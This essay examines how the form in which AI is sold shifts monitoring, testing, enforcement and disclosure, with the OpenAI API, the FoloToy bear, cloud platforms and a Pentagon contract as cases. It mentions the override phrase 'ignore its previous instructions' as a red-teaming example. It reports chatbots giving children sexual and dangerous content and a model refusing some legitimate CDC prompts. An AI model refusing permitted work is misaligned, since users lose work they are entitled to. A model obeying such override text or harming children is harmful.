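# Whether selling AI as a component or operating it changes who does safety work

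## Three ways to sell AI and the safety work each requires

An AI developer may license a language model to firms that build it into their own apps, send engineers to set the model up inside a customer's business, or run a finished product, such as a chatbot, for the public. The form of sale determines who stands between the developer and the user. It may therefore also determine who does the safety work, meaning the tasks that prevent, detect or repair harm from a system. Whether it does is an open question that matters to regulators and courts because they have to assign those tasks.

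In a component sale, a supplier provides a model, a driving system or a code library that another company, the integrator, builds into its own product. A travel website that answers customers' questions with another company's language model has bought a component. In managed integration, the supplier or a partner installs, configures and maintains the system inside the customer's business, as when a vendor's engineers connect a search assistant to a law firm's files and maintain it. In direct operation, the developer itself runs the finished service for end users, as OpenAI does with its chatbot, ChatGPT. The operator is the company that runs the service day to day, so the operators in these examples are the travel website, the law firm and OpenAI.

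Suppliers often sell language models as components through an API, an interface through which the customer's software sends requests to a model running on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. This arrangement is a hybrid because the integrator owns the product and deals with its users, but the supplier still hosts the model and can cut off access. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, report that suppliers reserve the right to dictate terms of use and to change, withdraw or cancel a service at will, while disclaiming legal responsibility for what happens through it. If a supplier instead publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, customers can run a copy on their own machines, and the supplier can no longer see their queries or cut off their access.

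### Why a safe model can become an unsafe product

Safety engineers have long doubted that a component can be made safe once and for all. If a model could be, the form of sale would hardly matter, because the supplier trains the model in every case. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Nancy Leveson (2003) calls safety an emergent property of systems and points out that serious accidents have happened while every component worked as specified. One of her cases is an American missile silo whose designers chose the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Nobody had considered that crews would also have to lower a fuelled missile. On the first attempt, the mechanism held until the last five feet, and the falling missile destroyed the silo.

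Reusing components makes the problem worse. Software components that had no dangerous effects in the Therac-20 radiation-therapy machine killed patients in the Therac-25. In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability with the example of a gun, which fires as reliably in an empty desert as in a crowded mall but is more dangerous in the mall.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply this argument to AI. A phishing email is an ordinary email whose malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a model cannot tell from an essay question whether a pupil is cheating or a teacher is preparing a class. They conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. They make exceptions for content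 that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual abuse material involving children, which a supplier can train a model to refuse. They think the argument is weaker for bias and accidents than for misuse.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream safety" for hazards that a model carries into any setting, such as instructions for making bombs, and "downstream safety" for the safety of a system in its context of use. Upstream work stays with the supplier however it sells AI, so any effect of the form of sale should be mostly on downstream work.

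### Seven tasks behind a homework chatbot

Suppose somebody wants to turn a developer's general-purpose language model into a homework helper for twelve-year-olds. In a component sale, an education company licenses the model through an API and offers a tutoring app to schools. Under managed integration, the developer's engineers install the tutor in a school's computer system and maintain it. Under direct operation, the developer runs the tutoring app itself, and families sign up with the developer.

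Schools have already tried such chatbots. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a study from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, examined logs with 282 prompts from one science class and 26,525 from a teaching chatbot that several teachers used. Pupils asked about sex, stabbing classmates and building a bomb, and the chatbot sometimes complied with sexual requests. One child wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" Safety work on a tutor like this consists of seven tasks.

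| Task | What it means for the homework chatbot |
|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model to decline sexual or dangerous requests |
| Testing | Trying unsafe questions on the finished tutor before pupils get it |
| Monitoring | Checking conversations for misuse or distress |
| User enforcement | Warning or suspending a pupil who keeps seeking forbidden material |
| Incident response | Stopping a harmful kind of answer and finding its cause |
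| Updates | Changing the model or its filters and checking the tutor again |
| Disclosure | Telling schools, parents and authorities about limits and failures |

For each task, it helps to ask who has access to the information needed to notice misuse or failure (visibility), who has the technical and contractual ability to change, restrict or stop the system (power to intervene), and who has a reason to do the task.

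The developer trains the model in all three arrangements. An education company can at most customise a hosted model with the tools the developer provides. But the developer's incentive to train the model to talk well with children may differ. A developer with its own children's app loses that business if the model talks to children badly, while twelve-year-olds are a small part of the market for a developer with thousands of corporate customers.

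Testing is harder to divide between companies. Khoo and colleagues put 299 questions to six models from early 2025 under four different system prompts, the standing instructions that an integrator places ahead of a user's messages. The shortest prompt only described a teaching assistant for children. The longest also gave the pupil's age and subject, ruled out irrelevant answers and asked for safe, age-appropriate ones. They found substantial variability in how well the models complied with child-safety expectations. Newer models would score differently, but a developer that tests only the bare model still cannot vouch for the tutor. The education company wrote the prompt, so it can test the tutor and improve the prompt, but it cannot retrain the model. Under direct operation, one company can improve the prompt and retrain the model. Managed integration comes close, provided the engineers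 test the tutor as they have configured it for the school.

A developer that sells AI through an API can do some monitoring, because its computers process every message. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is easiest to spot afterwards, by looking at the hundreds of queries one account has made, and in an API sale the account belongs to the education company. Unless that company passes along an identifier for each pupil, the developer can't tell which messages came from the same pupil. The education company can link messages to a pupil, and the school knows that pupil in person, but neither necessarily has time to review the messages. The two teachers whom Khoo and colleagues interviewed agreed that nobody could read every pupil's chats by hand. Under managed integration, the developer's ability to monitor depends largely on whether the contract lets its engineers read the logs.

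A developer's power to enforce rules depends on whose accounts it can suspend. If it runs the app, it can suspend one child, but if it sells through an API, it can suspend only the education company, which takes the tutor away from every child who uses it and loses the developer a paying customer. I expect developers to do that only in bad cases and the education company or the school to enforce the rules for individual children.

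Incident response and updates require somebody to trace faults across companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital where one firm updates its dictation model. The new version is better overall but mistranscribes some medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, and another firm's model, which predicts sepsis from those records, begins to miss cases. The second firm sees its product getting worse but may not know that the dictation firm exists. The education company has a similar problem if the tutor's answers change overnight. It can take the app offline at once, but only the developer can say what changed in the model.

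A single firm that owned the whole chain could stage its updates, test them together and repair the fault without anyone else's permission. Hopkins and colleagues expect the same firm to be worse at disclosure, because it has little incentive to admit fault and outsiders cannot see which part failed. They reason from incentives and have no data for the hospital example, but their analysis is a useful warning against treating direct operation as the safe choice for every task. A developer that runs the homework app, for example, is best placed to see its failures but may also have the strongest reason not to disclose them.

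### What people in the chain can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little further. Suppliers may not know the settings in which customers use their models. Customers typically lack access to the model and often to information about its training and testing. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no single actor can reliably assess the risks, because doing so requires both kinds of knowledge. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, which several organisations in a chain may add in layers, with each seeing only its own.

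This blindness is partly a choice. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI services typically make few if any checks on their customers' identities or intentions, and they suggest "know your customer" rules like those banks follow. A developer could ask the education company how old its users are. Cobbe and colleagues think such questions and technical monitoring would let developers see only a step or two further.

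Who does safety work also depends on what engineers consider their job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most could name possible harms, but most thought that dealing with them was the job of someone else in the chain. An engineer who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and cannot help it if a buyer makes gun barrels. Another, who assembled a translation demo from existing parts, did not accept full responsibility for the parts and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side." A third had no working hours set aside for addressing harms and so did nothing about them. Even after building a system at a customer's site, one participant's team lost track of what the customer did with it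 once the prototype phase ended, because follow-up work "does not scale."

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. I find the explanation plausible, but they interviewed 27 people, recruited partly through existing contacts, which is not enough to establish how common the attitude is. What engineers say about their responsibilities also doesn't establish what their companies do. The interviews include exceptions, too. One participant's company cancelled a contract after news reports about a customer's unethical use of its software, and another's vetted customers before selling to them.

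### Doing a task and answering for it

Who does a safety task, whether anyone does it, and who is held responsible when it fails are separate questions, though discussions of AI supply chains tend to conflate them. With the homework chatbot, the developer may assume that the education company monitors chats, while the education company assumes that the developer's filters make monitoring unnecessary. Nobody then monitors the chats, but a court could still order the developer or the education company to pay. A school might also read its pupils' chats carefully without any law requiring it to.

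A company can be legally responsible for a task through a duty or through liability. A duty is a task that the law requires in advance, such as testing a product before children use it. Liability is the obligation to pay after harm. A regulator may fine a company for breaching a duty even if nobody was hurt, and a company can owe compensation for a harm that no specific rule required it to prevent. A duty specifies the task and who must do it, whereas liability leaves companies to work out which precautions are worth their cost.

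Either tool works poorly if it lands on a company that could neither see the problem nor fix it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that regulation normally assumes the regulated party has both knowledge and control. They explain that a business using an AI system may not see a risk because suppliers keep what they know confidential, because suppliers don't know they have created the risk, or because it arises only when several companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the user's business mainly responsible but give developers and integrators a share according to their contribution, knowledge and control.

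Even when one company does everything, responsibility can get lost between its teams, though an injured family would at least know which company to sue. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of how accountability for AI breaks down, lists as one condition the sharing of responsibility among several roles, departments or levels of management, which can make it impossible to identify anyone as answerable.

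### What would count as evidence

Comparing firms that operate their own AI with firms that license it is a weak test. A large developer with a famous chatbot differs from a small tutoring company in its budget, its customers and the regulators who watch it, and any of these could explain why only one has a monitoring team. A better comparison holds the technology fixed and, if possible, the company too. Widder and Nafus found a small example, a firm that released the same machine-learning framework both as open-source code and as a download that required an email address. The participant who described it preferred the download because the firm then knew who its users were and could contact them. The form of distribution changed how much the firm knew about its users, but we can't tell from the interview whether the firm did any more safety work as a result.

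Even within one company, a difference in safety work between the AI it sells as a component and the AI it operates could reflect the customers rather than the form of sale. Companies don't choose at random what to sell and what to operate, and the two routes may reach different people, for example programmers and schoolchildren. Records of what companies did, such as suspended accounts, repair dates and court rulings, should count for more than promises in a policy. If a company did the same safety tasks equally well on both routes, that would be evidence that the form of sale matters little.

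*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces relationships among about 9,700 organisations and notes that one organisation frequently fills several roles. Microsoft has sold its email server as software and run it as a service, and OpenAI sells access to its models through an API and operates ChatGPT itself.

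## OpenAI's API and ChatGPT: one company selling both ways

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and sells access to many of the same models through its API, so comparing the two holds the technology and the company fixed. For ChatGPT users, OpenAI does the safety work itself. When somebody talks to a toy or a tutoring app built on the API, OpenAI still trains the model and screens requests for certain dangers, but it leaves most of the other safety work to the company that made the product. OpenAI's documents call these companies "developers". They are integrators, and usually operators too.

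| Protection | ChatGPT | A product built on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Testing the finished product | OpenAI | The integrator, on OpenAI's advice |
| Screening for dangerous requests | OpenAI | OpenAI, plus any filter the integrator adds |
| Age checks | OpenAI bars children under 13 and estimates who is under 18 | The integrator, if it wants them |
| Parental controls | OpenAI | The integrator, if it builds them |
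| Response to a user in crisis | OpenAI, through the model's training and alerts to parents | The model's training, plus whatever the integrator adds |
| Bans | OpenAI bans the account | The integrator bans the user. OpenAI can cut off the integrator, or one user if the integrator sends identifiers |
| User reports | Go to OpenAI | Go to the integrator |

### Protections that belong to the ChatGPT app

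OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the app is unavailable and switch off features such as voice mode. If the software flags signs of possible self-harm, trained staff look at the case and can alert the parent. In January 2026 OpenAI began using account activity to estimate whether users are under 18, and it restricts what those it judges to be minors can see. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age with a selfie.

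An integrator gets none of this with the model. Parental controls need accounts for parents and children, and an alert needs a parent's contact details and somebody to read the flagged conversation. A company that builds a homework tutor on the API has to provide these things itself or do without them. Because of OpenAI's training, the model may still urge a distressed pupil to seek help, but nobody will contact the pupil's parents unless the company or the school has arranged it.

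### What OpenAI recommends to integrators

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its guidance for API customers, covers much of the downstream work. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that scores text for unsafe content. It recommends adversarial testing, in which people try to break the product, for instance by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. It also recommends that a human review outputs before anyone relies on them, wherever possible and especially in high-stakes fields. OpenAI says customers should generally make users log in, and that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Customers should also give users an easy way to report problems and have a person read the reports.

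Nearly all of this is advice, typically worded as "recommend", "should generally" or "can help". An education company could ignore the whole list and still get answers from the model, but OpenAI's usage policies do bind the company. When Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* covered a toy built on the API, OpenAI said its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors applies to "every developer using our API". OpenAI therefore forbids certain results but leaves the integrator to decide how to prevent them.

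The most useful item on the list is the safety identifier, which lets OpenAI tell which requests came from the same person. The integrator creates it by hashing the user's name or email address, a process that always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. The integrator sends that string with each of the user's requests, so OpenAI can see that forty suspicious requests came from one pupil without learning who the pupil is.

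According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, software sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier, so later requests carrying it return an error while the integrator's other users are unaffected. Without identifiers, OpenAI can act only against the integrator. If high-risk requests keep coming, it returns errors and emails a warning. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the whole organisation's access to the model. Integrators therefore have a selfish reason to send identifiers, since one abuser could otherwise take their product down.

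Even so, OpenAI's guidance from August and November 2026 describes identifiers as "recommended but not required" and lists no exceptions. The integrator has to pass the same string separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces, or the link is lost. The integrator also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts to get new strings. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so mistaken blocks are hard to undo.

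Identifiers also have a narrower purpose than their name suggests. OpenAI's stated ground for restricting or blocking an identifier is currently risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. That covers someone who keeps asking a homework tutor how to grow a pathogen, but it doesn't obviously cover a tutor that talks about sex to a twelve-year-old. For products that accept uploads, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* separately advises integrators to use identifiers to link every upload to a user.

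### The work OpenAI keeps in both channels

Besides training the model, OpenAI screens API traffic with automated classifiers, which sort requests by risk, whether or not the integrator adds its own filter. If a user seems to be breaking the rules, OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs further checks, and it withholds the answer if the request fails them. Life sciences researchers can apply for less restricted access. OpenAI also checks models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) and maintains separate safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks.

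OpenAI has kept roughly the tasks that McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety, since instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in any product. It mostly hands over tasks where the right answer depends on who is asking. A frank explanation of sex may suit a medical student but be wrong for a small child, and OpenAI cannot tell from a hashed user name which of them is asking.

OpenAI probably had a commercial reason as well. If any product built on its models helped a user with a weapon, it would be a disaster for OpenAI, whereas parents may blame the toymaker for a badly behaved toy. The public record does not show how much each reason mattered.

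### Zero data retention and misuse monitoring

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Many businesses dislike this because they handle health records, financial data or other confidential information. OpenAI therefore lets approved customers sign up for zero data retention, under which it does not keep their text after processing a request. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but allows some product features to store it.

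Customers who choose either option accept responsibility for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. Because OpenAI has given up much of its own ability to do this safety work, the contract here assigns it to the integrator instead of recommending it.

Under zero retention, OpenAI's classifiers still check each request as it comes in, and if one flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. But OpenAI conceded in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the existing checks judged every interaction in isolation. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software,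 and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a conscientious administrator, but together they might be preparation for a break-in. A supplier that has discarded the first conversation cannot connect it with the second.

ChatGPT users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans cannot get zero retention, according to Axios, so OpenAI has more opportunity to spot a pattern in their behaviour than in that of people using a zero-retention customer's product. The form of sale does affect what OpenAI can see here, although the logs are removed by a contract term and not by the API itself. When an integrator uses the default terms, OpenAI still has 30 days of records.

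Competition makes it hard to tighten those terms. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models. Anthropic considered this essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, but warned that customers would dislike it and its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not do the same. OpenAI did not adopt such a rule, and Anthropic later planned to soften its own by letting these customers store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

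OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, a system it previewed in August 2026 and had added to its API documentation by November. Customers keep the text in storage they control. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert, investigates, and decides whether to show OpenAI any of the text. This should work well when an honest customer has a dishonest user, but it is less reassuring when the customer is the abuser, because the customer then holds the evidence. OpenAI could still end that customer's access based on the alerts.

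For such cases, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from one customer for one model if it reasonably needs to in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the requests that its classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which may also alert a customer who is misusing the model.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

The best-documented failure of an API product for children is Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, bought four AI toys for its *Toyland Report 2025* and was able to test three fully. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose other companies' models on a web page.

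With GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. Early in a conversation, it tended to offer a little information about sex or drugs and then change the subject. In longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it became sexually explicit. When a tester mentioned "kink", Kumma listed varieties and asked which would be the most fun to explore. The bear itself brought up teacher-student and parent-child role play. PIRG's researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way, but they were surprised by how readily Kumma escalated.

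OpenAI confirmed a day after the report that it had suspended FoloToy. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) listed advice on finding and lighting matches among the findings that led up to the suspension. But Kumma was running a model from Mistral, a French company, when it gave PIRG the step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. OpenAI could not have prevented that answer by improving its own model or watching its own traffic, and only FoloToy could check all the models it offered.

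The sexual conversations did involve OpenAI's model, and they fit a weakness the company had already described. In August 2025, amid a wrongful-death suit by the family of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "less reliable in long interactions". It was describing its own service, so operating the model directly had not prevented the problem either. But OpenAI can change ChatGPT when it learns of such a weakness. With the bear, FoloToy had to know about the weakness and respond, for example by limiting the length of conversations.

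The two other toys suggest that a toymaker's own precautions matter a great deal. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio, kept to clear limits even in long conversations. Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. Miko 3, a small robot, retained little of what a child had said from one prompt to the next, which made it less engaging but left less room for a conversation to drift. PIRG could not establish exactly which models these toys were running, so this is not a clean test of the same model in three products.

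Nobody seems to have tested Kumma thoroughly before parents could buy it. Neither FoloToy's public statements nor OpenAI's mention testing the bear before sale, and PIRG noticed that FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not advertise robust safeguards. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* reports a letter asking FoloToy and five other toymakers to publish the answers about safety that they were due to give two US senators. Outsiders discovered the failure by buying the toy and talking to it for an hour. OpenAI has not said that its monitoring flagged similar conversations earlier.

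OpenAI could cut off access to its model. FoloToy could stop selling its Kumma bear and also change how the bears it had already sold behaved, because Kumma depends on FoloToy's online service. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then, as Futurism reported, suspended sales of all its products. FoloToy says it audited its products, strengthened its moderation and sent new safety rules through its cloud system. It later stressed in *Building AI Toys for Families* that the pause "was not a regulatory requirement".

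The bear was back on sale within a month. According to AFP, FoloToy's website now listed it as running on Coze, a chatbot platform from the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI's suspension stopped its model from talking to children through Kumma but could not keep the toy off the market. PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, and *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the toy no longer taught children about lighting matches or about kinks. FoloToy had changed both the model and the rules around it, so the retest cannot show which change helped.

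In March 2026 PIRG tested the sign-up processes of five AI companies. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

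By then FoloToy was again advertising access to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore considers whether FoloToy is misdescribing its product, has opened an account under another name, or is running one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published. A ban is weak if a company can evade it with a new email address and another credit card, but nobody has shown that FoloToy did this.

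### How much of the 2024 criticism still holds

In February 2024, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*. The report called AI companies' protections for users of their own chatbots minimal and their safety requirements for API customers "almost nonexistent". Microsoft was a partial exception, because it required content filtering on the OpenAI models it sold through its cloud. The report recommended that companies turn moderation on by default, keep access to the text whenever a customer got permission to turn moderation off, and give every user a way to complain to the model's developer.

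Six months later, Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* reviewed the public policies of six developers, including OpenAI, and found that none had made the changes the think tank had recommended. Its clearest example compared two chatbots built on OpenAI's technology. Users could report a bad answer in ChatGPT to OpenAI, but Snapchat's app let them report one from its chatbot, My AI, only to Snapchat. The think tank pointed out that an integrator that is breaking OpenAI's rules has no incentive to pass such a report on.

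Part of the criticism is now out of date. In 2024 the think tank complained that developers did not explain how they would enforce their policies against API customers. OpenAI has since published its enforcement steps, which go from errors to warnings to cut-offs, and it can block a single user if the integrator cooperates. It still publishes too little for outsiders to judge how often it uses these measures against API customers.

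The complaint about requirements holds up better. In late 2026 integrators can still choose whether to use OpenAI's moderation tool, test their products adversarially or send safety identifiers. OpenAI advises them to give users a way to report problems but does not ask them to forward the reports to OpenAI. Zero retention is close to the opposite of what the think tank wanted, although Private Safety Processing restores some of the monitoring. The sign-up test also suggests that OpenAI can take on a customer without learning that the customer's product is for children.

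### The case for leaving it to the integrator

A serious argument for OpenAI's division of labour is that only the integrator knows its users. FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear, and it could set the bear's instructions, ask parents for a child's age and decide which subjects were off-limits. OpenAI received text and might have had to guess whether the speaker was a child, a parent trying out the toy or a consumer advocate. A rule strict enough for Kumma would severely limit a product for doctors or novelists. In *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit treats Kumma as an early illustration of how unpredictably generative AI can behave once embedded in a consumer product. That unpredictability is a reason to test the product as well as the model.

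The argument is convincing about setting rules for each product and responding to individual users, but it is weaker as a reason for OpenAI not to know what the product is. Asking takes almost no effort, as Anthropic's sign-up form shows. An integrator's instructions to its chatbot also pass through OpenAI's computers with its users' messages, and those for a children's toy will often mention children. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's study of the sign-up process, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for kids. With such a list, OpenAI could demand test results or safety identifiers from toymakers and leave other customers alone.

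Questions at sign-up would not be enough by themselves, because applicants can lie and companies may not hold them to their answers. Google forbids integrators to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys online described as running on its Gemini models. OpenAI told PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models, and it has not released a chatbot for that age group, but it lets several toymakers build its models into products for young children.

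## AI installed for a customer: cloud platforms, on-site engineers and the US military

When OpenAI sells a model through its own API, it hosts the model and can check every request. Many large businesses instead buy models from the cloud company that already stores their data: Amazon Web Services (AWS) through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry on Azure, or Google Cloud. The buyer still builds the product, but the cloud company often takes over monitoring from the model's maker.

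### Who can read the prompts on a cloud platform

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers, gives OpenAI none of the customers' prompts or answers, and monitors for abuse without OpenAI's involvement. Microsoft's software looks for signs of repeated abuse and, when it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's text for review. AI models review it first, and Microsoft employees can then read text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

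Anthropic's model, Claude, is available in the same Microsoft catalogue, but Anthropic operates it rather than Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs the service on Azure's computers or its own and reviews what its safety systems flag. A business that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude therefore also changes which company may read its employees' prompts.

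On Bedrock, AWS does this work for Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps all prompts and answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line on general sale, for up to 30 days. Its staff may review them, and it passes nothing to Anthropic. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS required customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic. By November AWS had stopped the sharing and taken over the human review, although customers were buying the same model in the same way. Google Cloud still requires customers to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic.

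| Model and platform | Who looks for abuse | Whose staff may read flagged text | What the model's maker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's | No prompts or answers |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Everything, since it runs the service |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS | Nobody's, except to check suspected child abuse images | No prompts or answers |
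| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Google's | Prompts and answers |
| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Google | Google's, for customers on its standard online terms | Google is the maker |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company's rules for Fable "follow the model" to every platform. The rules require 30 days of storage and automated review, but Anthropic doesn't insist on doing this work itself. A supplier can therefore require monitoring as a condition of resale and leave the reseller to do it. Without such a condition, there may be little to review. For example, AWS keeps no prompts or answers from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, whatever setting the customer chooses.

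Attacks spread over many requests are harder to spot when each cloud provider monitors only its own platform. AWS can connect accounts within Bedrock, but if an attacker splits the work between Bedrock and Google Cloud, each company sees only part of the evidence.

### Which customers can opt out

Cloud providers offer the easiest exemptions from data storage to their biggest customers. Microsoft accepts applications to modify abuse monitoring only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. If it approves an application, it stops storing the customer's text for human review. Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts to its own ordinary models for up to 90 days, but it exempts customers that have negotiated a master agreement. AWS and the model's maker decide together on zero data retention for each account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse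 detection*, customers eligible for a new Anthropic programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can use Fable without any data storage until the end of 2026.

There is a reasonable case for exempting large customers from monitoring. A cloud company knows a large bank better than it knows somebody who signed up with a credit card, and the bank has its own security department. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic, and a bank's exemption also covers anyone using its stolen credentials.

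After a customer opts out of human review, Microsoft may still run automated checks on each request as it passes through. If the checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. AWS and Google can ask a customer for an explanation and suspend one that doesn't provide it.

Other safety work stays largely with the customer. AWS holds customers responsible for what they and their users enter and for what the models generate. AWS handles incidents in the Bedrock service and leaves those on the customer's side to the customer, according to its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*. Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not Anthropic's, and it advises customers to run their own safety evaluations of both.

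### Engineers inside the customer's business

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both launched ventures that send engineers into customers' businesses to build and maintain systems that use the AI companies' models. The industry calls them forward-deployed engineers. An engineer who has connected a model to a law firm's files knows what the system is for and which mistakes would do harm. The engineer can test the finished system and report its faults directly to the people who train the model.

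What the engineers can see depends on the customer, though. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries. These customers wanted any human review of flagged conversations to be done by their own employees, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. Its software searches for misuse, but the customer can keep the stored text, and the customer's staff handle any alerts. A customer that won't let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations is unlikely to let a visiting engineer browse its logs.

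The supplier may also lose track of the system once on-site work ends, as one team in Widder and Nafus's interviews did, unless the contract pays for retesting whenever the model changes. Customers will probably ask the supplier for help when a model blocks legitimate work, but people who are misusing it will not complain. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

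### What Anthropic could see and stop at the Pentagon

That court order contains an unusually detailed account of what a supplier can do once its model is inside a customer's systems. The order comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including the defence software company Palantir. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

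Anthropic trained the models. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new model before it went into use, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic also could not read the prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. To update Claude, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department would then test. The government did not dispute any of this in the California case.

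Anthropic's staff held security clearances and had a close relationship with the customer, but the company could see less of how the customer used its model than OpenAI can see of a toymaker's API traffic. Its position resembled that of a developer that has published its model's weights.

Anthropic did have a contract. Its usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited two things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition and might never have found out if the department had broken one.

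### The argument over lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

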